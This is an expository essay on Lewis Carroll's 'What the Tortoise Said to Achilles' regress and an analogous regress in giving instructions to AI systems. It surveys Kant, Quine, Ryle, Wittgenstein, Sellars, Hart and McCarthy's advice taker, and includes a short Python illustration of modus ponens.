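# Carroll's regress of inference rules and what it shows about giving an AI its goals

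## The 1895 puzzle and its counterpart for AI instructions

Carroll's regress is a puzzle about what it takes to draw a conclusion. Lewis Carroll published it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895 as a three-page dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument and accepts that the conclusion follows from them, but insists that Achilles first write down "the conclusion follows" as a further premise. The same demand can be made of each new list of premises, so the list grows without end and they never reach the conclusion. A similar regress seems to arise when people give instructions to an AI. Designers want the system to do what they meant, not merely what they typed, and the obvious remedy is to tell it so. But "do what I meant" is itself an instruction that the system has to interpret.

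Lewis Carroll was the pen name of Charles Lutwidge Dodgson (1832–1898), author of the *Alice* books. He lectured in mathematics at Christ Church, Oxford, for 25 years and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll*, began to turn from geometry towards logic in the mid-1880s. Moktefi and Abeles (2016), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a journal issue named after the dialogue, report that the dialogue drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although an earlier puzzle of his in *Mind* had drawn several immediately. Philosophers have discussed the dialogue ever since without agreeing on a solution or even on its point. Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, remarks that it has as many interpretations as interpreters.

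### Premises and rules

An argument, as logicians use the word, consists of some statements that support another. The supporting statements are the premises, which the reasoner starts from and accepts as true, and the statement they support is the conclusion. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, gives an example that comes to this:

- Mary is English.
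- If Mary is English, then she is British.
- Therefore, Mary is British.

The second line is a conditional, a statement of the form "if P then Q". Carroll, like other logicians of his day, calls it a Hypothetical. Someone who asserts a conditional asserts neither P nor Q. For example, one can be sure that Mary is British if she is English without knowing where she comes from.

The step from the first two lines to the third is an instance of modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A rule of inference permits a step from some statements to another. It is not another statement in the list, and it is neither true nor false. It can be sound, which for Pavese means that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In the example, only the word "therefore" marks the rule.

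Every such rule does have a statement that describes it. For modus ponens that statement is "if P, and if P then Q, then Q", which holds whatever P and Q may be. Marion and Okada, in *Making Rules Explicit and Following Them*, set the two side by side in symbols, roughly as follows, where ∧ stands for "and", → for "if … then" and ⊢ for the step itself:

- the statement: (P ∧ (P → Q)) → Q
- the rule: P, P → Q ⊢ Q

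A rule of inference is good exactly when the matching statement is a truth of logic. Marion and Okada call such correspondences "transfer principles", a term they take from the logician Stewart Shapiro. These correspondences help explain why people so seldom distinguish the rule from the statement, since anyone who reasons by a good rule can also produce a matching true statement if asked, as the Tortoise repeatedly asks Achilles to do.

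### What the Tortoise grants

The dialogue opens with Achilles sitting on the Tortoise's back, having caught it despite the ancient argument that he never could. The distances in that race kept shrinking. The Tortoise now offers to describe a different race-course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps but which consists of infinitely many distances, "each one longer than the previous one".

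The example is a short argument from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry. Statement A is a general principle: "Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other." Statement B is the premise that the two sides of a particular triangle are "things that are equal to the same". The conclusion, which the Tortoise labels Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise then describes two readers who might not accept Z. The first grants that Z must be true if A and B are, but does not accept A and B. The second accepts A and B, but not the conditional that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles thinks both readers should give up Euclid, but he agrees that neither is yet logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, logically, to accept Z.

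Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing conditional, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles then says the Tortoise must accept Z, but this relies on a new conditional, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise suggests that someone might fail to see that D is true, and so accept A, B and C but not Z. Achilles admits that this is possible, though "such obtuseness would certainly be phenomenal", and asks the Tortoise to grant D as well. The Tortoise grants D and asks what would happen if it still refused Z. Achilles answers that "Logic would take you by the throat". The Tortoise replies, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", so Achilles writes down E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Some months later Achilles is still writing in a nearly full notebook,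 and the Tortoise counts the latest step as the thousand and first, with several million to come.

Here is the start of the series in symbols:

| Already in the notebook | The step that would give Z | The statement describing that step |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B ⊢ Z | C: (A ∧ B) → Z |
| A, B, C | A, B, C ⊢ Z | D: (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D ⊢ Z | E: (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z |

Whenever Achilles is about to take the step in the middle column, the Tortoise has him write down the statement on the right, which then appears in the notebook in the next row. The entries get longer each time. Written out using only the letters A, B and Z, C contains three letters, D six and E twelve, and the number keeps doubling.

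All of these conditionals are true. C is true because A and B could not both hold while Z failed. D is true because its if-part includes both C and everything C requires for Z, so D would still hold if any other statements replaced A, B and Z. E and its successors only add conditions to the if-part of a true conditional, which cannot make it false. So the Tortoise would be mistaken to reject any of them, and it rejects none. Retellings are sometimes unclear about this. In the main text of Marion and Okada's version, the Tortoise refuses to grant D, though they add in a footnote that Carroll's Tortoise ends up granting the conditional and refusing to apply it.

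The Tortoise never reaches Z because it accepts each rule as another premise without applying it. Once the Tortoise has accepted A, B, C and D, it accepts everything in the if-part of D, which is a conditional. To get Z from D, it would have to move from the if-part to the then-part, using modus ponens. Writing down a description of that move produces E, another conditional whose if-part the Tortoise accepts. The notebook is one line longer, but the Tortoise still has not made the move. Douglas Hofstadter, whom the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), observed that whatever Achilles regards as a rule, the Tortoise "immediately flattens into a mere string of the system".

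Strictly, modus ponens comes in only with C, since the original step from A and B to Z applies a general principle to a single triangle. Philosophers usually change the example so that it involves modus ponens from the start. *Rules and Self-Citation* (Simchen 2023), for example, starts from "P" and "if P then Q" and adds lines of the form "from (1) and (2), (3) follows". The regress then continues as in Carroll's version.

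Carroll's only known comments on the piece come from his correspondence with George Frederick Stout, the editor of *Mind*. He told Stout, in a sentence quoted in Engel's *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise* (2005), that the paradox depends on a fact about hypotheticals: the truth of the "Protasis" (the if-part), the truth of the "Apodosis" (the then-part) and "the validity of the sequence" are "three distinct propositions". The two stubborn readers fit this, since each accepts something that the other does not. Engel takes Carroll to be distinguishing premises from rules of inference. That may go slightly beyond what Carroll wrote, because he still counts the validity of the sequence as a proposition, and Achilles can write any proposition in his notebook as another premise. Carroll may not have been the first to see the difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he was, but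 Marion and Okada find the point that adding a rule as a premise achieves nothing in the work of Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian logician of the previous generation.

People routinely use modus ponens, so Pavese treats Carroll's puzzle as a question of how they do it, not whether they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can count against a theory either because it reveals a separate fault or because the endlessness is itself the objection. Carroll's regress is the second kind, because a reasoner who had to accept every rule as a premise before using it would always have one more premise to accept first. Most philosophers have dropped that requirement, though they disagree about what should replace it.

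### "Clear out the old files"

Suppose an AI system maintains an office's shared drive, and the manager tells it to clear out the old files. "Old" could mean unopened for a year or replaced by a later version, and "clear out" could mean delete or move to an archive. A contract signed seven years ago and still in force counts as old on some of these readings, and she would be appalled to lose it.

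So she adds, "Do what I mean by that." This is a sensible thing to add, but it is also a sentence, and it too has several readings. What she means might be the files she had in mind as she typed, if she had any particular ones in mind. It might be whatever she would answer if the system stopped to ask, or the result she would be glad of next month when somebody needs the contract. To settle the matter she adds, "And read that clause as I mean it." Now the system has the word "mean" before it again, with the same choice to make. In the style of Carroll's notebook:

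- I₀: Clear out the old files.
- I₁: Do what I mean by I₀.
- I₂: Read I₁ as I mean it.
- Iₙ₊₁: Read Iₙ as I mean it.

This is the intent regress, in which each instruction needs a further instruction to fix how its author meant it. The system can accept every instruction in good faith, but it still has to interpret each one. The added instructions can be useful, since "Do what I mean" may well prompt a system that already interprets instructions sensibly to check the contract again. The regress is a problem only if the system has to rely entirely on such instructions to work out what the author meant.

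The manager might try to end the series with one clause that covers itself, such as "read everything I tell you, this sentence included, as I mean it." Simchen examines a similar device for Carroll's puzzle, which replaces C with the premise that Z follows from A, B and this very premise. A Tortoise that accepts the new premise has already accepted that Z follows from all three, so it cannot go on to question that and demand D. Simchen thinks this makes the Tortoise's position much less interesting, but grants that the Tortoise may still fail or refuse to draw Z. Similarly, the manager's clause stops the list from growing, but the system still has to interpret the clause.

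A system must also act on an instruction once it has interpreted it correctly. One system may misread the manager, take "clear out" to mean "delete", and erase the contract while trying to obey her. Another may understand her and still not do what she wants. When she asks, it correctly replies that she wants the superseded drafts in the archive and the contracts left alone, but then it leaves the drafts where they are or deletes everything. Explaining again what she meant won't fix this second failure, because the system already understands her. If she adds "and now act on this", it may understand that too and still not act on it.

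Carroll's Tortoise easily understands A, B and C, so it seems closer to the system that understands but does not act. Engel makes a similar distinction in the dialogue, between whether it is reasonable to believe Z and what moves someone to believe it. Simchen considers a distinction between accepting a rule as true and accepting it as a guide to action, but rejects it as a defence of the Tortoise.

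### Stated and built in

If another sentence does not close these gaps, the natural candidate is something about how the system works. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry. An interpretive disposition is a disposition to take instructions in one way rather than another, such as taking "clear out" to mean "archive" wherever nobody could undo a deletion. An executive disposition is a disposition to act on an instruction once the system has interpreted it. The system that explained the manager's wishes correctly and then ignored them had suitable interpretive dispositions but lacked the executive one.

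Guidance is stated when somebody gives it to a system as text or data that the system must read and apply. It is built in when it is part of how the system works and nobody supplies it as text to be read at the time of use. Design, evolution or training can put it there, so built-in guidance need not be hand-coded or innate. For example, a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, might acquire in training a tendency to archive files when it is unsure about deleting them. No programmer coded that tendency and the model did not start out with it, but it is built in because it operates even when the model is given no sentence about archiving. If the manager types "when in doubt, archive" at the top of each request, that guidance is stated.

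The same content can be both stated and built in, and it can change from one to the other. A developer might train a model on a document until the model behaves as the document describes, then stop using the document. Something similar happens when a clerk learns the office's filing rules well enough to file without looking them up.

The intent regress raises two questions. Must some interpretive dispositions be built in, or could a system get all of its ways of interpreting instructions from instructions? And if some must be built in, what makes them the right ones and keeps them in place? Answering the first question would leave most of the second open. A system with a built-in tendency to take "clear out the old files" as an order to wipe the drive would also need no further clauses before acting, even though it had misread the instruction.

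## First answers, from Kant to Hart (1781–1961)

More than a century before Carroll's dialogue, Immanuel Kant argued that having a rule is not enough to know how to apply it. In the twentieth century, several philosophers reached much the same conclusion while writing about logic, skill, language or law, some with Carroll in mind. They agree that using a rule takes something other than a further rule, but they describe it very differently.

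### Judgment and convention

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant says that understanding supplies rules and that judgment is the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. He argues that general logic cannot supply rules for judgment. Because general logic ignores the content of thought, it could tell people how to sort cases under its rules only by giving them another rule, and applying that rule would take judgment again. Kant concludes that judgment is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught.

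Kant says that a physician, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules, and even teach them profoundly, yet stumble in applying them. The person may lack the natural gift for judgment, or may not have had enough training through examples and actual practice. He thinks the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgment. They also do some harm, because they seldom fit a rule exactly and they get people used to treating rules as formulas. He calls examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame in which infants learned to walk.

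Kant thinks that judgment generally cannot have rules, but he makes an exception for transcendental logic, his study of the concepts that all experience requires, such as cause. He thinks it can specify in advance the cases to which those concepts apply. It does not do this for ordinary concepts such as "dog". Kant says that the concept of a dog gives the imagination a rule for sketching a four-footed animal in general, but he calls the way this works "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul" and doubts that anyone will ever uncover it. So he names what ends the regress but hardly explains how it works.

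Kant's regress also differs slightly from Carroll's. Kant's physician has trouble recognising cases, whereas the Tortoise readily recognises that A, B and Z are a case of valid reasoning. A system ordered to archive every superseded draft might, like the physician, be unable to tell which drafts are superseded. In this respect Kant's regress is closer to the intent regress than Carroll's is.

Kant takes the rules of logic for granted and asks how people apply them. The American logician W. V. Quine used a regress against a theory about where those rules come from. According to conventionalism, the truths of logic are true because speakers have settled by convention how to use words such as "if" and "not". Engel names the philosopher Rudolf Carnap as the target. Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, first builds the theory up as generously as he can, with a short list of general conventions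 that between them would make every truth of logic true. He then asks how anyone gets from a general convention to a particular truth. With the earlier example about Mary in place of Quine's own, the argument runs like this:

1. The convention: whatever statements x and y may be, if x and "if x then y" are both true, then y is to be true.
2. "Mary is English" and "If Mary is English, then she is British" are both true.
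3. Applying 1 to these statements: if "Mary is English" and "If Mary is English, then she is British" are both true, then "Mary is British" is to be true.
4. So "Mary is British" is to be true.

The move from 2 and 3 to 4 is modus ponens. But line 1 was supposed to be the source of modus ponens, so the conventionalist has to appeal to line 1 again, this time with line 2 as x and line 4 as y. That yields a longer conditional like line 3, and drawing a conclusion from it takes modus ponens again. Quine cites Carroll in a footnote here. He adds that the move from 1 to 3, from a general statement to an instance of it, runs into a similar obstacle.

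The trouble arises because people have to derive the truths of logic from general conventions. There are infinitely many of these truths, so people cannot declare them true one at a time. Quine also puts the difficulty in terms of meaning. The conventions are supposed to give "if", "not" and "every" their meanings, but nobody can explain the conventions to someone who does not already understand those words.

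Quine considers a way out. Perhaps people observe the conventions in their behaviour first and put them into words later, much as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He concedes that this fits what people actually do, and that it avoids the regress. His doubt is whether "convention" still explains anything. When people agree that "Cambridge" on its own will mean the one in England, and then talk accordingly, it is clear what the agreement contributes. When nobody could have communicated the convention until after everyone was following it, Quine finds it hard to tell following it from disregarding it, and he suspects that the word has become an idle label. The same doubt applies to dispositions. To say that a system has a built-in rule for reading instructions may add nothing to the remark that it usually reads them in a certain way. (Saul Kripke later turned Carroll's puzzle against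 Quine's own view that logic is open to revision.)

### Knowing how

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacks a view he calls intellectualism in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), a lecture he developed into a chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On this view, an action is intelligent only because the person also considers some truth or principle about how to act. Ryle replies that people can also consider principles intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, none could ever begin. He compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

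His main example is a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all from memory but still plays badly. He is unlikely to think of the right maxim at the right moment. If by luck he does, he may not see that it is the right one or how to apply it. More maxims about when to use maxims would not help him.

Ryle then retells Carroll's puzzle as a story about a dull pupil. The pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this, recites it alongside the premises, and still does not see. The teacher adds another conditional, and so on. Ryle says he has met no successful solution to the puzzle. He argues that the teacher has mistaken an ability for a piece of information. Someone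 who knows a rule of inference knows how to move from accepting some facts to accepting others, and shows it by drawing valid conclusions and catching fallacies, which people could do before Aristotle wrote any logic down.

The pupil differs from the Tortoise in that he fails to see that the conclusion follows, whereas the Tortoise grants that it does. If the Tortoise has Ryle's know-how and is declining to use it, it isn't held back by a lack of skill. Ryle also addresses this case. He points out that his opponents need a go-between to carry a principle from contemplation into action, and that this go-between would have to be partly a thinker and partly a doer, and so would need a go-between of its own. He also admits to filling and lighting his pipe while agreeing with his own arguments for smoking less. His lecture therefore covers both failures in the office example, misreading an instruction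 and understanding it without acting on it, although he does not treat them as separate problems.

Ryle thinks stated rules belong in lessons. He calls them "banisters for toddlers", which gives them roughly the role Kant gave examples. Skilled people can also extract rules from what they already do, as Mrs Beeton did in her recipes.

Towards the end of the lecture Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces blind habits such as a circus seal's tricks or a recruit's way of sloping arms, from training, which produces skills. The recruit who learns to shoot and to read maps also learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct one, so he can go on to teach himself. In the 1949 book Ryle says that knowing how is a disposition, but not a "single-track" one like a reflex or a habit. A system that archives every file because it has learned to archive would have a disposition and need no further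 instructions, but Ryle would not credit it with knowing how to keep an office's records.

Later defenders of intellectualism reply that Ryle's regress applies only to a crude version of their view, because knowledge of a truth may guide what people do without their first considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* quotes the philosopher Jason Stanley to this effect, and objects that if knowledge can guide action without any intelligent act of applying it, there was no need to invoke it to explain intelligent action. The intellectualists' reply seems fair to a point, since Ryle has not shown that skill contains no knowledge of truths. But it gives up the idea that a reasoner has to read and apply each rule, because knowledge that guides someone who never consults it is built in, whichever kind of knowledge it is.

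Peter Winch extended Ryle's point beyond logic in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He held that learning to infer is learning to do something, beyond being taught how statements are related. He treated Carroll's puzzle as one case of a general truth, that no set of explicit precepts sums up a human activity, because people also have to know how to apply them. Winch was writing about how to understand a society, and he thought an observer who had only a list of its rules would not yet understand what its members do.

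### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Unlike Ryle's dull pupil, a pupil in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) does not get stuck, which makes him more worrying. He has learned to write out series of numbers on orders such as "+1" and "+2", and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says that he went on in the same way and thought this was what he was meant to do. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to start by adding 2 and to increase the step by 2 each time they pass another thousand. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit the pupil's reading too.

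The teacher would like to say that the right step is the one that accords with the order as he meant it, which is nearly what the manager told her AI system. Wittgenstein asks what this meaning consisted in. The teacher did not think in advance of writing 1002 after 1000, 1868 after 1866, and so on without end. If he says he meant the pupil to write the next number but one after every number, that is another sentence, and what follows from it at each step is what is in dispute. Wittgenstein does not doubt that the teacher would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him, but he compares this to the teacher's saying that he would have jumped in to save the pupil from drowning. It is a fact about what the teacher would have done, and it can be true even if he never ran through the series in his mind.

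Adding interpretations does not settle what a rule requires, because each one, in Wittgenstein's phrase, "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If any action can be interpreted as fitting a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, and then nothing counts as following or breaking the rule. Wittgenstein thinks this reflects a misunderstanding. There must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", which people show when they follow the rule or go against it in actual cases. He proposes using "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. An interpretive disposition, such as a tendency to take "clear out" to mean "archive", is not an interpretation in this sense, because it does not replace the manager's sentence with another.

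Wittgenstein's positive account starts by asking what connects a signpost with what a walker does. Part of the answer is that people have trained the walker to react to it in a certain way, but Wittgenstein says this explains only how the reaction came about. The walker goes by the signpost only if there is also a regular use of signposts, a custom. Wittgenstein denies that one person could follow a rule just once in history. He also denies that anyone can follow a rule "privately", since thinking that one is following it would then be the same as following it. The test of how someone means a formula is, for example, how people always use it and how they learned to use it. When justifications run out, he says in remarks 217 to 219, he is inclined to reply, "This is simply what I do."

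Readers disagree about how much of this is an answer. Kripke finds in it a sceptical argument that no fact about a speaker determines what the speaker means, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out at length. On any reading, the pupil shows that ending the regress is not enough. He asks for no further instructions and goes ahead with complete confidence. His disposition came from ordinary training, and he passed every test up to 1000.

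In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars found a regress in the natural idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about that word, so to obey it, a learner must already understand a language for talking about words. That second language has rules too, and the learner would need a third language to obey those. The regress never ends, so if the idea were right, nobody could learn a first language.

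Sellars thought it too weak to reply that children merely behave as if they were obeying rules, because behaviour can match a rule by accident. He looked for something between obeying a rule and merely matching it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. His example is the dance by which a bee signals where to find nectar. The bee does not have the whole dance in mind and is not trying to comply with it. Still, its turns do not fit the pattern by accident, since bees dance this way because earlier bees whose turns fitted the pattern did better. Sellars thought a child could similarly learn to make the moves of a language because of the system those moves belong to, without first obeying any rules about it. Of all these accounts, this one comes closest to explaining what it means for guidance to be built in. It also offers some reply to Quine, since the history of the behaviour gives a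 sense in which the pattern explains it.

Robert Brandom, who draws on both Wittgenstein and Sellars, made the regress a foundation of *Making It Explicit* (1994). People can apply any explicit rule correctly or incorrectly. If another explicit rule were always needed to determine which, the rules would never end, so some standards of correctness must be implicit in what people do. Brandom looks for these standards in the way people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He argues that regularities in behaviour alone cannot supply them, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as the pupil's first 1000 numbers do, and someone who departs from one regularity always conforms to another.

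### Canons of interpretation

Lawyers have long written instructions that others will read later, in circumstances the writers did not foresee. They also have standing rules for reading these instructions, called canons of interpretation. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses these canons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and his remarks are the closest early match to the intent regress.

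Hart begins with two fathers teaching their sons to take their hats off in church. One takes off his own hat and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave". His son might wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he does it, or whether the hat has to go under the seat. The other father puts the rule into words, which Hart argues removes fewer doubts than it seems to. Under a rule against taking vehicles into a park, a motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, an aeroplane or a pair of roller skates is one. Somebody has to decide whether such things are close enough to the plain cases, because they do not come labelled as instances of the rule.

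Hart says that canons of interpretation can diminish the uncertainty but not eliminate it, since they are themselves general rules about the use of language, and their own general terms need interpretation. Under one familiar canon, a general word that follows a list covers only things of the same kind as those on the list. If a park's notice forbids "cars, buses, motor-cycles and other vehicles", a keeper applying this canon has to decide whether a child's electric car is of the same kind as a bus. The answer depends on whether the kind is "things with motors", which includes the electric car, or "things that could run somebody over", which doesn't. The manager's "do what I mean by that" works like a canon, with "mean" as the general term that needs interpretation.

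Hart's conclusion is milder than Carroll's, because he accepts that readers can apply a statute to plain cases. These cases recur in familiar settings, and people generally agree in their judgments about them. Without this agreement, general words would be useless for communication. The canons then help with some of the remaining cases. An instruction about intent can help in the same way if the system already handles the plain cases as people do.

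He also raises a difficulty that has no counterpart in Carroll. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unsettled. When they banned vehicles, they chose peace and quiet over motor-cars. They never considered whether peace and quiet mattered more than the pleasure children get from electric toy cars, so they had no intention about toy cars for a keeper to discover. Someone has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. The same could easily happen with the shared drive. If the manager has never thought about scans of receipts whose paper originals have since gone missing, there may be no fact about whether she meant them, and even a perfect reader of her intentions would have to ask her or decide for her.

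Hart does not think a more detailed rule would solve the problem, because it would settle questions in advance, without knowledge of the cases, that people can settle sensibly only when they come up. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, a later article on the chapter, argues that this is his main reason for leaving judges some discretion, and that readers have been wrong to rest his case on the nature of language. That seems right about discretion, but Hart's remark about canons still concerns language, and it would hold even if lawmakers wanted to leave judges no choice.

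### Keeping rules apart from premises

Many philosophers think Carroll's puzzle requires none of this. According to Engel, the most usual moral is that a rule of inference is not a premise. Bertrand Russell drew it in 1903 by distinguishing "implies", which can relate statements that nobody has asserted, from "therefore", which a person uses to move from one asserted statement to another. J. F. Thomson's "What Achilles Should Have Said to the Tortoise" (1960) places Achilles' mistake at his first concession, when he agrees that the Tortoise need not accept Z until it has accepted C. Achilles had no reason to start the list, because if Z follows from A and B, the argument is complete without C, and if Z does not follow, C is false and writing it down will not help.

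Peter Geach raised a similar objection against Ryle, who had described a rule of inference as a kind of ticket or licence for drawing a conclusion. According to Engel, Geach held that a valid argument needs neither a licence nor an extra premise.

This seems correct as an account of validity. Nothing in Carroll's dialogue shows that Euclid's argument has a gap. It is also good advice about instructions. A manager makes Achilles' mistake if she comes to believe that none of her orders is complete until she adds a clause explaining how to take it, when a competent clerk would understand the order without one.

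But suppose that the Tortoise accepts the distinction and divides its notebook into two columns, "Premises" and "Rules". Under "Premises" it writes "Mary is English" and "If Mary is English, then she is British". Under "Rules" it writes modus ponens, and it agrees that nobody should ever copy this rule into the premises column. The list of premises has stopped growing, but "Mary is British" is still not on the page. To put it there, the Tortoise must see that the two premises have the form that the rule mentions, and then write the conclusion down. Labelling modus ponens a rule accomplishes neither step. Separating rules from premises lets Achilles stop adding premises, but it doesn't explain how anyone gets from what he has written to the conclusion, Z.

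Justifying the rule does not fill the gap either. *Re: Lewis Carroll* (Rapaport, 2010), a message to students about a paper by the philosopher William A. Wisdom, describes one attempt. Wisdom agrees that rules cannot be premises and takes the regress to show that further arguments cannot justify modus ponens, but he thinks a truth table can. The table lists the possible combinations of truth and falsehood for P and Q, and in the only row where "P" and "if P then Q" are both true, "Q" is also true. This is a good reason to trust the rule. But to use it in Mary's case, someone must reason that both premises are true, that her case therefore belongs in that row, and that she is therefore British, and a Tortoise that refuses to draw conclusions would refuse these steps too.

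One could insist that such a Tortoise does not understand the word "if". Engel quotes a 1954 version of this objection by a philosopher named Brown, who held that to know that if P then Q is to be able, on learning that P, to see that Q. This view has some merit, and it would explain why the Tortoise seems so odd. It also implies that understanding a conditional includes a disposition to infer, so there is more to understanding sentences than accepting them. Thomson could reasonably reply that how people come to make inferences is a question for psychology, not logic, but someone building a system to carry out instructions needs an answer to the psychological question as well.

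### Skill, custom, training or judgment

None of the writers who ask what stated rules depend on thinks the rules are useless. Kant's physician needs his pathology and Hart's judge needs her statutes. The writers differ over what else must already be in place for rules to work. For Kant it is a talent that some people have more of than others. For Ryle it is a skill acquired through practice and correction. Sellars looks to a history of selection or learning that leaves behaviour in a certain pattern, and Wittgenstein to training within a shared custom. Hart relies on general agreement about plain cases, with a choice where that agreement ends. Quine is the exception, since he doubts that calling the unstated part a convention explains much.

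These answers can overlap, because a skill usually takes training and often belongs to a custom. They lead to different judgments when somebody does things differently from everyone else. Suppose one experienced clerk files contracts by expiry date, while the rest of the office files them by date of signature. If filing is a skill, we judge her by how quickly people find the contracts, and she may be the best clerk in the building. If the custom is what matters, she is not following the office's rule, however well her method works. Wittgenstein's pupil is harder to judge by results, because nothing in the story depends on which numbers he writes. He is wrong because he doesn't use "+2" in the established way.

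Each answer also suggests a different response to Quine's worry about how to distinguish following a rule from mere regularity. Ryle would look for signs that the person notices and corrects mistakes. Sellars would ask why the behaviour has its pattern, and Brandom would ask whether other people treat departures from it as errors. Kant offers no test except whether a person gets cases right. If people keep getting them wrong because they lack the natural gift, he calls the failing stupidity and says it has no remedy.

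## How computers end the regress (1958–1984)

Kant left the use of rules to natural talent, but engineers have to build it into a computer. To get from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", the computer needs a mechanism that carries out the step. A very small program is enough to show such a mechanism, which Carroll's notebook lacked.

### A notebook and a procedure

The Python program below keeps a list called `store` that corresponds to the notebook. Each conditional in `store` is a pair consisting of a list of conditions and the result that follows if they all hold. The notes after the # signs are for human readers.

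```
store = ["P", (["P"], "Q")]      # "P" and "if P then Q"

def add_conditional():           # Achilles' method
    store.append((list(store), "Q"))

def modus_ponens():              # the missing step
    for entry in list(store):
        if type(entry) is tuple:
            conditions, result = entry
            if result not in store and all(c in store for c in conditions):
                store.append(result)
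```

`add_conditional` takes everything now in the store and adds the statement that if all of it is true, then Q. `modus_ponens` looks for a conditional whose conditions are all in the store, and adds its result. The counts come out as follows:

| Stage | Entries in the store | Conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 |
| After adding 1 conditional | 3 | 0 |
| After adding 2 conditionals | 4 | 0 |
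| After adding 1,000 conditionals | 1,002 | 0 |
| Back at the start, after running `modus_ponens` once | 3 | 1 |

Running `modus_ponens` on the store of 1,002 entries also yields Q, but it derives Q from the original conditional, so the thousand added entries make no difference.

If somebody now pastes the text of `modus_ponens` into the original store as a third entry, the store will contain a complete description of a procedure that yields Q. It still won't contain Q unless the computer runs that procedure.

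The Tortoise could fairly object that the running procedure is also text, which another program, the Python interpreter, has to read and carry out. The text includes the word `if`, so the interpreter must already be able to go from a true condition to the code that follows it. This objection became a practical problem in the 1980s, when programmers built a language whose interpreter runs on a copy of itself.

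### The advice taker

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, the American computer scientist John McCarthy presented his idea for a program that would work as far as possible from statements. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes how people would improve this "advice taker" merely by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. In earlier programs, such as one by Newell, Simon and Shaw that proved theorems, the rules of thumb for finding a proof were part of the code. McCarthy wanted even those rules to be sentences. He went on to develop the programming language Lisp. His group at MIT designed it for experiments with the advice taker, according to the abstract of his *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I*.

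The design included one part that was not advice, an "immediate deduction routine" that would take a list of premises and write down whatever followed from them in one step. It would probably have a single rule of inference, which combined modus ponens with substituting particular things for variables. Quine had argued that conventions could not supply these two steps. McCarthy did not expect this routine to be intelligent, but without it the advice taker would have stored premises without drawing any conclusions from them.

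His example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises cover things like where the car is, where one can walk and drive, and what he wants. The last premise amounts to this: if a two-part plan would bring about something wanted, do the first part. From these premises the routine would deduce `do(go(desk,car,walking))`, and the program would then act, because it carries out any conclusion that has the form of an order.

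McCarthy describes that last premise as "the one which causes action to be taken". This is true only because of the obeying. In a program that deduced without obeying, `do(go(desk,car,walking))` would be one more sentence in memory and the man would stay at his desk. The premise is stated, and the tendency to act on "do" sentences is an executive disposition. (Yudkowsky's word for such a part, in *Created Already In Motion*, is a "dynamic", something that happens in a system and is not data it stores.)

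McCarthy saw the need for a fixed part. He wanted people to be able to improve every aspect of the program's behaviour "except the most routine". He also planned a short list of "standing orders", which would help the program find relevant facts and would change only in a major revision. But the standing orders are sentences that the deduction routine has to read, so they are stated rather than built in, however rarely they change.

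In the discussion after the talk, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher of language, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained that "walk to your car" does not follow from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that he meant the logic to be faultless but could not guarantee the premises, and that he had deliberately made the example too simple. Bar-Hillel's better question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed. Ryle's stupid chess player has the same trouble picking out the maxims he needs. McCarthy had conceded that running the routine on everything the program knew would take too long, and he said that any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that chose the premises. He promised to work those out in another paper before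 he started programming. A deduction routine stops Carroll's regress, but a machine that has one may still be very bad at working out how to get to the airport.

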